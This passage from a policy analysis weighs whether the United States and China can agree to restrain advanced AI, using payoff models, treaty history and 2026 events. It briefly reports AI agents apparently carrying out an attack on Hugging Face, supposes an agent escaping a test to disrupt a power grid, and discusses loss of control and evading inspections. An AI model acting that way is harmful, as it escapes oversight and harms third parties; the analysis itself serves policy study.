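A leader who believes that powerful AI is close has more reason to fear it, but also more reason to fear that a rival will get it first. The earlier numerical example of agreement between leaders can include both fears. Joint restraint was worth 10 to each leader, racing alone 6, racing together 4 and being left behind −12, so a leader would hold back only if she was more than 80 percent sure that her rival would too.

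Suppose a short timeline makes the technology itself more frightening and takes 4 points off every outcome in which anybody races. The leader then needs to be only about 67 percent sure to hold back, so one who is 70 percent sure would hold back instead of racing. But suppose she also concludes that whoever falls behind will never catch up, which lowers the value of being left behind to −32. She again needs to be 80 percent sure, so she races as before. If being left behind seems even worse, the short timeline makes restraint less likely than it was before.

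Americans who expect advanced AI soon have drawn different conclusions about what to do. Leopold Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence within about a decade and argued that the United States had to build it before China did. Jack Clark and his co-authors on the September paper about automated research see a similar prospect as a reason to watch the companies more closely. A leader who thinks advanced AI is imminent will hurry, but whether she hurries to build it or to oversee its developers depends on what she fears most and whether she thinks a rival would hold back.

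A short timeline also leaves less time to build trust or set up inspections. Two governments that expected the danger in 2045 could spend ten years testing ways to check each other's data centres. If they expected it in 2028, they would have to choose between an agreement they could barely verify and no agreement. Warnings that give a date could therefore do more good if they came with a remedy that governments could put in place in time.

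### Scoring AI

The imminence condition is met if leaders expect the harm within their own planning horizon. Forecasts count only if leaders plan around them. We judge, with low confidence, that AI does not meet this condition.

The US government acts as if powerful AI is coming soon. Trump gave the Super Intelligence Force 120 days to report, and the order he signed in June set up classified tests of new models. But those tests deal with hacking, and the Force's stated priority is to keep the United States ahead in AI. If the harm were a Chinese lead in AI, the United States would meet the imminence condition. No public budget or order shows that Trump expects a danger to everyone during his term.

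The Chinese evidence is more ambiguous. In April 2025, Xi asked for early warning and emergency response for AI, which could mean that he expects serious trouble within a few years. But he also supports open models, which suggests that he does not. Confidence is low mainly because outsiders cannot see his private planning.

Clayton's report, due around the start of February 2027, could change the American half of the grade. For that to happen, the report would have to treat loss of control as possible before 2029, and Trump would then have to give an agency the money and a deadline to prepare for it.

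## What countermeasures cost and who bears the cost

Even a president who expected an AI catastrophe before 2029 would want to know what preventing it would cost. Restraint can cost a country in three ways. Direct expense is the money governments and companies spend to comply, for instance on inspectors or new equipment. Benefits forgone are the useful things people would otherwise have had, such as a drug that a more capable model would have helped find. Exposure is the harm a country suffers if it keeps its word and its rival cheats.

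### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and cleaned electronic parts. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from these gases could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol. They agreed to freeze CFC use at 1986 levels from 1989, then cut it to 80 percent of those levels in 1993 and 50 percent in 1998.

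American officials estimated the costs and benefits before the United States signed the Montreal Protocol. *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore, 1987), a White House memo from May of that year, estimated that a freeze and a 20 percent cut would prevent about 993,000 American deaths from skin cancer among people then alive or born by 2075. Moore valued those lives at roughly $1.3 trillion and put the cost at no more than $13 billion, a ratio of about 100 to 1. Five days later, the Domestic Policy Council's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987) described the aim as "an environmental policy in which the benefits outweigh the costs". Campaigners used stronger language, and one warned of an emergency that would dwarf Chernobyl. But Moore's argument was an ordinary cost-benefit comparison, so the protocol's success may owe less to framing ozone loss as a threat to humanity than its place on Sears's list suggests.

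The Environmental Protection Agency published a fuller estimate after the signing. Its *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) estimated that a treaty like Montreal would cost the United States $21 billion up to 2075 and bring it benefits of $3,575 billion. If no other country took part, the cost would stay the same and the benefits would fall to $1,373 billion, still about 65 times the cost. The United States therefore faced almost no risk of a net loss, even if every other government ignored the treaty.

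These figures depend on the value the EPA gave a life ($3 million) and on how heavily it discounted the future. When it raised the discount rate from 2 to 6 percent, the benefits from preventing cancer deaths alone were still about 12 times the cost. *The High Cost Of Cool*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, estimated a much higher cost of $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over ten years for American refrigeration and air conditioning. But that estimate was for the complete phase-out that governments adopted later, and even its top figure is far below the EPA's estimate of the benefits.

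DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's CFC capacity in the mid-1970s, began supporting limits on CFCs in 1986. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, attribute this largely to profit. CFCs had made little money since American consumers turned against aerosols in the 1970s. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill to make them. But customers would not pay that price while CFCs were on sale, so DuPont needed government limits to create a market for substitutes. Refrigerator buyers hardly noticed the higher price, because the gas was a small part of a refrigerator's cost. Maxwell and Briscoe also credit public alarm about the ozone hole and the threat of stricter American rules.

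Substitutes for CFCs were less ready than people often assume. DuPont had identified several by the late 1970s, found them too toxic or too expensive, and stopped funding the research. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025) finds that the Montreal Protocol increased work on alternatives. An earlier version of the paper reported that patents on CFC substitutes rose by 400 percent after the signing, relative to patents on similar molecules unrelated to ozone. Governments therefore accepted limits before they knew the full cost, and then helped to lower it.

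They also acted before scientists had agreed on the cause of the ozone hole. When the treaty was signed, some researchers still thought natural processes might be responsible. Soon afterwards, evidence from research aircraft pointed strongly to chlorine, and an international panel confirmed the link in March 1988. DuPont announced within days that it would stop making CFCs. Poorer countries objected that they had not caused the problem, since industrial countries used more than 80 percent of the gases. In 1990 the industrial countries agreed to set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change.

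### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention seemed to require little sacrifice because governments thought the weapons were of little use. Germs act slowly, and an attacker can't be sure where the wind will carry them or whether they will infect his own troops. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and some of Nixon's advisers feared that germ weapons would give poorer states a cheap way to threaten it. When Nixon renounced germ weapons in 1969, he gave up little of military value, so his decision is weak evidence that he put humanity first.

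The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Negotiators left chemical weapons, which armies valued more, for a separate treaty. That treaty, which was not completed until 1993, includes inspections.

About two years after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug maker while developing biological weapons. It eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992, under Boris Yeltsin.

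The United States could accept a treaty without inspectors because Soviet cheating posed little threat to its ability to deter an attack. That ability survived nearly two decades of cheating. The case also shows that one government may value a weapon that its rival considers useless. Both governments consider AI extremely valuable, so neither is likely to accept an agreement on trust.

### How good does inspection have to be?

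A simple model shows how the three costs interact. Suppose two states would each lose 100 units in a catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is 10 percent if both race, 2 percent if both hold back and 6 percent if only one races. Each state that holds back loses 3 units in direct expense and forgone benefits. A state that cheats undetected gains 12 units. If it is detected, both states resume racing.

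| Choice | Calculation | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | −2 − 3 | −5 |
| Both race | −10 | −10 |
| Cheat, undetected | 12 − 6 | 6 |
| Cheat, detected | Both race | −10 |

Both states prefer joint restraint to a race, but each would do better by cheating in secret. If *d* is the chance of detection, cheating is worth 6(1 − *d*) − 10*d*, or 6 − 16*d*. A state will comply only if cheating is worth no more than −5, so *d* must be at least 11/16, or about 69 percent.

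The amount of inspection needed depends heavily on how much a country would gain by cheating in secret. If the gain were only 1, no inspection would be necessary, which is roughly how the US government saw biological weapons. If it were 50, inspectors would have to catch 91 percent of cheats. Aschenbrenner fears that a breakout near superintelligence would be decisive, which amounts to claiming that the gain would be at least 50.

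Inspectors also have to be quick. Even if they always catch a cheating state, but so late that it keeps half of its gain, it ends up at −4, which is better than the −5 it would have had by complying. If the cheating state's undetected gain of 12 is the honest state's loss, the honest state ends up at −21, much worse off than in an open race.

Suppose instead that a race by both sides carries only a 4 percent risk. Each state then loses 4 if both race and 5 if both show restraint. Neither would want the agreement, even if inspections made it certain that the other would comply. With these numbers, restraint is worth having only if it lowers the risk by more than three percentage points. A government can therefore accept that inspections would work and still reasonably refuse a treaty because it thinks the danger is small.

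### The price of four AI measures

**Incident notification** is the least burdensome countermeasure. It needs a few officials, a secure line and a shared idea of what counts as serious, and nobody has to delay a model. The main risk is exposure, because a report can reveal a weakness or a secret project. But incidents that reach other organisations are hard to hide, so a state would gain little by staying silent about them. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its systems on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). In September the United States and China announced a channel for alerts of this kind.

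Pre-release testing takes time as well as money. Trump's June order lets the government see a model up to 30 days before release. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026) reported that Anthropic was earning more than $65 billion a year by the end of July, or about $5.4 billion a month. A month's delay would cost Anthropic much less than a month's revenue, because customers would keep paying for the older model. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, a country that waits a month falls behind by a month's growth, about 19 percent.

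Testing also protects the country that does it. A government that finds a dangerous flaw in an American model helps Americans whether or not China tests its own models, much as the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had. Letting testers block a release is much riskier for a state, because it could lose its lead to a rival that ignored the same rule. Neither side can tell from outside how seriously the other treats a failed test.

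**Compute limits** would cap the computing power that a company may use to train one model. They would reduce the value of an enormous investment. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Some of this spending would keep its value under a cap, since the same buildings can run existing models for customers, but investors are also paying for better models.

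Inspectors could easily find the data centres. The largest AI data centre in September 2026 drew about 946 megawatts, nearly the output of a nuclear reactor, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026). But satellite images cannot show whether the chips inside are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. If inspectors would find 90 percent of secret data centres but only 30 percent of forbidden training runs in declared ones, anyone cheating would train in a declared one. The effective detection rate would then be 30 percent, far short of the 69 percent in the model.

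*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to detect violations, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. If each had a one-in-five chance of catching a violation and they were fully independent, the chance that at least one would catch it would be about 74 percent. But the technical checks still need development, and a government that could defeat one of them might well defeat several.

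Verification carries its own risk, because inspectors may learn things they were not sent to find. This problem contributed to the failure of the Baruch Plan. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) suggest that states could reduce it by separating the computers that train advanced models from those that run military systems. That would help protect military secrets, but companies would still worry about inspectors seeing their methods. Rendall and colleagues warn that, as methods improve, developers may eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Inspectors who enforce a cap by watching large data centres would then miss them.

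**A pause** would stop companies from training more capable models. Some have already tried short ones. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had suspended one kind of training for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In late September, OpenAI announced a broader pause and shelved the planned release of a new model.

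These pauses do not seem to have frightened investors. On 29 September, days after the broader pause became public, Reuters reported in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* that the company was seeking money at that valuation, up from $852 billion in March. A company that expects to start again soon can evidently afford a few weeks' pause. This is much weaker evidence that it could afford a halt of several years, and a company that stops alone can restart whenever a competitor gets too close.

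In February 2026, Anthropic gave up a promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. A company loses little by accepting evaluators if its competitors refuse them, but it could lose the market by slowing down alone, so Amodei left that for joint action.

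### Would a halt burden only a few people?

Supporters of a moratorium sometimes argue that it would be easier to impose than climate policy. Cutting carbon emissions changes how billions of people travel, eat and heat their homes, while only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models. Supporters also argue that states would be giving up an expensive project that has not yet produced superintelligence, so nobody would lose something they already had.

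This is a good argument about daily life, because people could go on using today's models during a halt. But far more money is involved than there was for ozone. The EPA's figure of $21 billion for the whole period to 2075, even if tripled for inflation, is less than a tenth of what four companies planned to spend in 2026 alone. Chip makers, builders, lenders and pension funds now depend on that spending. Patients and researchers who would have gained from better models would also lose, although they may never know it.

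A burden that falls on a few can also be harder to impose than one that falls on many. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that protecting the ozone layer was politically easy because the gains went to a few powerful chemical companies and the costs were spread thinly among users. They predicted in 1997 that climate policy would be harder because its costs were concentrated and its benefits widely shared. A halt on AI resembles climate policy in this respect. It would protect everyone else, but the companies that would bear the costs can reach the president directly, as Musk and Zuckerberg reportedly did over the draft order in May.

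An AI treaty would go more smoothly if some large company stood to gain from it, as DuPont stood to gain from the Montreal Protocol by selling substitutes for CFCs. The leading laboratories might profit from testing rules that smaller rivals could not afford to meet, and makers of specialised medical or scientific systems might gain from a limit on general ones. A pause would give the leading laboratories no substitute to sell. It might benefit whichever company was ahead when it began, which gives the others a reason to oppose it.

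The same difficulty arises between countries. China would worry that a pause would keep it behind, and the United States would worry that China would cheat and catch up. Better inspection would ease only the American worry, so China would probably want something else in return, such as access to chips or models.

### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumption behind the usual case for racing to build superintelligence should lead people to reject a race. The assumption is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed states. A rival that saw this coming, they reason, might bomb the data centres before the system was finished. If spies stole the system, the lead would disappear. A system strong enough to defeat every army would also be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and the rush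 to finish would leave little time for safety work. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overthrow their own government.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two powers face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it expected the other to. Their illustration gives each state 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. The other two payoffs are printed the wrong way round, since as printed a state should cooperate whatever its rival does. Once swapped, they give 2 to a state that races alone and 0 to the one it leaves behind. A state should then cooperate if it thinks the chance that its rival will cooperate is above one-ninth, or about 11 percent. In the earlier example of two fearful leaders, the threshold was 80 percent. The two examples have the same structure, but Katzke and Futerman assume that winning a race alone is worth very little and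 that being left behind is hardly worse than both states racing.

Whether inspection has to be excellent or merely adequate also depends on how dangerous leaders think the technology is. In the compliance model, a state gains by cheating because racing alone carries only a 6 percent risk of catastrophe. If that risk were above 17 percent, the state would do worse by cheating than by complying, even if nobody found out, and inspectors would only have to reassure both sides. AI researchers' estimates of the risk of catastrophe fall on both sides of 17 percent, though AI Impacts did not ask them about a state that races alone.

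*The Manhattan Trap* gives another example, which shows why a state might race anyway. An American president thinks there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if the United States builds it. She thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back, and she considers that outcome just as bad, so she decides to build it. An agreement would change her mind only if it lowered the chance of China building it to less than 10 percent.

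Rendall and colleagues also fear a race but cite several reasons to doubt that rational leaders would avoid one. Officials may consider defeat as bad as extinction. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom they quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and expect some governments to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. The political scientist James Fearon thinks nuclear powers could find countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If he is right, there is less reason to attack a rival's data centres or to race for a decisive advantage. Ordinary competition for smaller gains would continue, and *The Manhattan Trap* does not claim that its argument would stop it.

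Katzke and Futerman's most optimistic claim about verification has become less plausible. They accept that states could hardly control AI in general, because military and civilian uses look alike and AI will spread through the whole economy, but they thought a project to build superintelligence would stand apart from civilian work. By late 2026 the companies closest to superintelligence were selling their most advanced models to the public and training the next ones in the same kind of data centre. Inspectors would have to distinguish a commercial upgrade from a step towards superintelligence, and a single model could be both.

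Even so, the paper considerably weakens the case for racing by showing that a president cannot assume both that superintelligence would be decisive and that China would let the United States finish it without interfering. Rendall and colleagues suggest that joint safety research might succeed where other agreements fail, because it would help whichever side built superintelligence first to keep control of it. It would also cost less than a pause, if the two sides could share safety methods without making each other's systems more capable.

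### Scoring the four measures

As of late 2026, the four measures do too differently on the two parts of the cost test to share one grade.

| Measure | Better than racing for both? | Cheating does not pay? | Grade | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Yes, at very little cost | Mostly, since victims often notice | Met | Medium |
| Pre-release testing | Yes | Only if testers cannot block a release | Partly met | Medium |
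| Compute limits | Only if racing is dangerous enough | No, because inspectors cannot yet see what the chips are doing | Not met | Low |
| A pause | Only if racing is dangerous enough | No, for the same reason | Not met | Low |

The grade for notification covers only incidents that reach other organisations. A laboratory could still hide an accident that stayed internal, and its government might help. Confidence in the grades for compute limits and a pause is low because both depend on the size of the danger, which is disputed. If racing alone were risky enough, cheating would not be worthwhile even without inspectors.

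Two kinds of evidence could raise those grades. A trial in which American and Chinese engineers checked what a data centre was training, without learning how the training was done, would show that detection is possible. Evidence from the companies that their most advanced systems are becoming harder to control would make restraint more attractive and cheating less so. Governments could begin the trial now. It would require a few chips, and they would face some embarrassment if it failed.

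## Whether cooperation requires détente

American and Chinese engineers could test ways of checking each other's data centres even while their governments disagreed about nearly everything else. Many people doubt that the governments would let them, because they think rivals will not jointly restrain a powerful technology until their broader relations improve.

Détente is a general and deliberate easing of tensions. The condition on relations requires only stable strategic relations, meaning that the two governments can go through a crisis and still talk to each other.

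Warmth between leaders is different from détente. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they held hands and briefly hugged. Trump said that while the two of them were in charge "we are never going to have a problem", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. That assurance depends on both men being in office, and Trump leaves in January 2029. Stability is also different from parity, or roughly equal strength. The United States and the Soviet Union had parity in the early 1980s, but relations between them were bad. A trade truce is narrower than détente because it only suspends particular tariffs for a time. In September the American and Chinese governments extended theirs by two months, to 10 January 2027.

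### The argument for détente first

The case runs as follows.

1. States will restrain a powerful technology only if they trust each other to do the same.
2. Rivalry destroys that trust.
3. The rivals therefore have to reach détente before they can agree on restraint.

A state needs confidence that its rival will comply before it holds back, but that confidence can come from inspection as well as from belief in the rival's good intentions. In the earlier example of two fearful leaders, prompt inspection also lowered the confidence that each needed from 80 percent to just over 50 percent. A state that gains from a measure whatever its rival does, as the United States did from cutting CFCs, needs no such confidence. The claim that restraint requires trust is most convincing for measures like a cap on computing power, where a state could gain a lot by cheating and inspectors could not yet catch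 it.

Rivalry makes governments more suspicious about some things than others. American and Soviet forecasters, for instance, exchanged weather data from the 1960s because it improved both sides' forecasts. Xiao (2026) similarly argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation on AI should exist alongside competition.

The conclusion also assumes that only a general easing of tension can create the missing confidence. But two governments might start with a small agreement, keep it, and improve their relations as a result. To choose between these accounts, we need cases in which either cooperation or détente occurred without the other.

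### Smallpox and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed to the World Health Organization that countries eradicate smallpox, which was still killing about two million people a year in the mid-1960s. Over the next two decades the Soviet Union gave more than a billion doses of vaccine, and an American doctor, Donald Henderson, led the intensified campaign that began in 1967. The last natural case appeared in Somalia in 1977. During those two decades the superpowers also went through crises over Berlin and Cuba, and the United States fought a long war in Vietnam against an army that Moscow helped to arm.

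The smallpox campaign did not require the superpowers to trust each other much. The vaccine protected a village no matter who supplied it, and a doctor could test a batch before using it. Cooperation in public health also did little to change what armies did. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet germ-weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, later wrote that the Soviet military kept smallpox as a weapon. Smallpox became more useful as a weapon after the campaign succeeded, because countries stopped vaccinating people. If he was right, one part of the Soviet state was exploiting a success that another part had worked for. The campaign shows that rivals can cooperate without détente, but it is weak evidence about restraint because neither side gave up anything it valued.

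The Non-Proliferation Treaty did require restraint, but mostly from countries other than the United States and the Soviet Union. States that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons and promised not to help others get them. All other members promised never to acquire them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The two countries submitted identical drafts in August 1967 and signed the treaty in July 1968, while American aircraft were still bombing North Vietnam.

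Seven weeks after the signing of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. President Lyndon Johnson dropped a planned summit in response, and the Senate put off its vote on the treaty. But the treaty, which had not yet taken force, survived this serious crisis, and the Senate approved it the following March by 83 votes to 15.

Relations between the superpowers were better in 1968 than during the Cuban missile crisis, and the two governments had since opened a hotline and banned most nuclear tests. The broader policy of détente came mainly after 1969. Some easing may have helped, but the superpowers did not need to settle their rivalry first. They did not need parity either, since the United States had roughly three times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. They also did not need much trust, because the inspectors visited other countries. Their hardest dispute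 was over a proposed NATO nuclear fleet partly crewed by West German sailors, and a treaty became possible once the United States gave up that plan.

### The cuts after 1985

The history of the arsenals themselves gives more support to the argument for détente, though détente evidently does not guarantee restraint. During the détente of the 1970s, the superpowers agreed on limits but hardly any cuts. Their 1972 agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, and both sides then fitted missiles with several warheads each. By 1986 the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads.

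The deep cuts followed a change in Soviet policy under Mikhail Gorbachev. He accepted intrusive inspections on Soviet soil, which earlier leaders had resisted. In February 1987 he also stopped making a deal on medium-range missiles conditional on limits to American missile defence. Under the treaty he and Reagan signed that December, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. A second treaty in 1991 limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules.

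Nothing on that scale had happened while relations were bad, so this is the best evidence that large sacrifices require better relations. But relations had not fully improved before the first treaty. Soviet troops were still fighting in Afghanistan when Reagan and Gorbachev signed it, and the Berlin Wall stood for almost two more years. The treaty was itself part of the improvement. Inspectors then lived beside a missile factory in each country for years, which probably did more for mutual confidence than the speeches had.

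Gorbachev also needed to cut military spending, and nobody in Washington or Beijing can plan on a similar change in the other capital.

### Does cooperation have to leave the balance of power alone?

A different explanation for these cases is that rivals cooperate whenever a measure leaves their relative power intact, however bad relations are.

| Measure | Relations at the time | Effect on the superpowers' relative power |
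|---|---|---|
| Smallpox eradication, 1958–1980 | Repeated crises | None that either expected |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Partly eased; war in Vietnam | Little; kept both ahead of other states |
| Missile launcher freeze, 1972 | Détente | Little; kept existing forces in place |
| Medium-range missile treaty, 1987 | Improving quickly | Unequal; larger Soviet losses |
| Long-range weapons treaty, 1991 | Cold War nearly over | Equal ceilings |

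The 1987 treaty is the exception, since the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles. But it kept thousands of warheads that could reach the United States, so it could still deter an attack. Rivals may accept unequal losses as long as both can still defend themselves. Five agreements can't settle the matter, partly because the table leaves out the many proposals that failed.

This explanation applies differently to the four AI measures whose burdens were graded earlier. Incident notices and most kinds of shared testing would not change the balance of power. A cap on computing power or a pause would affect it more, because either would keep China behind. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council staff member, said at a panel discussion that China is close enough to believe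 it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on cooperation. A country might accept a freeze more readily if it had no hope of catching up or had already caught up.

### What the two governments have agreed about AI

Official talks on AI between the United States and China began in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after Biden and Xi agreed to hold them the previous November. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, Chinese officials objected to American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. More than two years then passed without another official AI dialogue, which Xiao finds remarkable given how fast the technology was developing.

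Biden and Xi did reach one understanding in between. In November 2024, they agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and each government included this in its written account of their meeting in Lima. As far as anyone knows, neither government had planned to hand that decision to a machine, so neither had to give anything up by agreeing.

At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced it before the White House did, although Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed it in interviews. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit records an agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but that agreement doesn't show that the two governments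 have achieved such stability.

Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the first round in September 2026, during trade talks in New York, according to China Central Television (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported on 24 September that China's Commerce Ministry called it the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism. They had already held AI talks in Geneva. Chen's *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) had described the planned meeting as the first official one devoted only to AI in Trump's second term.

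Xi was in Washington that same week. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), he and Trump agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and on a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House listed the same two items but used its own term, "super intelligence". As Stan points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the White House text does not define "incident". Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, added that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

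Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel would first require each government to make its large AI companies report serious incidents domestically. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other and find technical staff to run the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the threshold to involve serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

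Even this modest measure requires some trust. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that a government could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. Suppose an agent escapes from an American company's test and disrupts a Chinese power grid. A call from Washington within the hour could prevent retaliation, but only if Beijing believes the explanation. Beijing might doubt it, because a government that had attacked on purpose would also claim an accident. The call would be more credible if Washington shared technical records that Beijing could check.

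On 10 November Bessent told an American audience that the dialogue would help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters report.

The statements from the Shenzhen talks gave little detail on AI. Bessent said the leaders agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions, but no written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account includes no specific limit on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that nobody has said which operations count as major or how either side would check compliance. The agreement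 Bessent described is weaker on paper than the Lima understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons but which both governments put in writing.

Trump went further the next day, telling reporters that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi would adopt "joint guardrails". In September he had been reluctant to add any guardrails. But he did not say what the joint guardrails would be or when they would be adopted, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). At the same appearance he said "Whoever wins SI wins", quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

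The second round of the dialogue was due before the end of November. United Daily News (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper, gave the date as the 27th, but it is unclear whether the meeting took place.

### Chips, copying and Taiwan

Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips. Washington has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026 it said it would review licences for certain advanced chips case by case. The new rule also covers remote access, in which a Chinese company rents computing power from a data centre abroad instead of importing chips. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Bessent's department therefore helped write it while he was leading the American side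 of the AI dialogue.

Bessent sees no contradiction between the understanding on military AI and competition with China. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he treats the two as separate and calls an American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, described the same policy more critically to Global Times, as joint management of the risks while Washington keeps its advantage.

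Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested in May that the governments discuss chips in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere, according to TAG24. Separating the issues seems to have worked for alerts, since the tighter controls did not stop the summit. It could not work for a limit on computing power, because such a limit would restrict chips, and China would be discussing it with the country that already rations its supply.

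Accusations of copying create a different obstacle. In distillation, a company trains its model on a stronger model's answers to gain some of its ability cheaply. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing this. By May 2026 the White House was accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, TAG24 reported. In October the US government ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). American companies that fear copying will hesitate to show Chinese evaluators how their models behave, which could limit the exchange of testing methods that Bessent wants.

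Taiwan is the most dangerous dispute because it could lead to war. Commersant's *China to buy 17 bil in US farm products per year* reports that Xi warned in Beijing in May of possible conflict if the two countries mishandled the issue, and that the White House's fact sheet left Taiwan out. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (2026) reported that Trump repeated in Shenzhen that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. A president who badly wanted an AI agreement might be tempted to offer more. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, has urged Trump to keep Taiwan policy, including arms sales, out of any bargaining with Beijing.

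Disputes over Taiwan have already led China to cut off talks with the United States. China cancelled or suspended several sets of military talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei. High-level military contacts resumed only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. In July 2024, two months after the Geneva talks on AI, China suspended arms control talks in protest at American weapons sales to Taiwan.

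### How much further can small channels go?

McGuire thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the present relationship allows. Melanie Sisson of Brookings does not expect breakthroughs soon either, but she told VOA that even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would be content if each side began by explaining how it sees the risks and what it can do about them at home.

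Small agreements build more confidence when an unreliable government would be tempted to break them. Suppose an American president thinks Beijing is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and that a reliable government keeps 95 percent of its promises on minor matters while an unreliable one keeps 70 percent. After five kept promises, she should be about 82 percent sure that Beijing is reliable, just above the level she needed in the earlier example. But if the promises are so easy that an unreliable government would keep 93 percent of them, her confidence should rise only to about 53 percent.

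The historical record is mixed on whether limited cooperation leads to broader agreements. The hotline of 1963 came before the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the arms agreements of the 1970s, although fear of another Cuban missile crisis could explain all of them. The American and Chinese militaries have had a forum on safety at sea since 1998. They held its annual meeting in Shanghai while Trump and Xi were in Shenzhen, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026). In nearly three decades the forum has not led to any limit on either navy, but reducing the risk of collisions is useful in itself.

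McGuire is probably right about anything that would slow one country's AI development. Cooperation is more feasible on measures that don't change the balance between the two countries. Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. They could compare such rules without adopting the same ones. If a government reported an incident that embarrassed it, that would be better evidence of its reliability than another round of talks.

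### Deterrence as a substitute for trust

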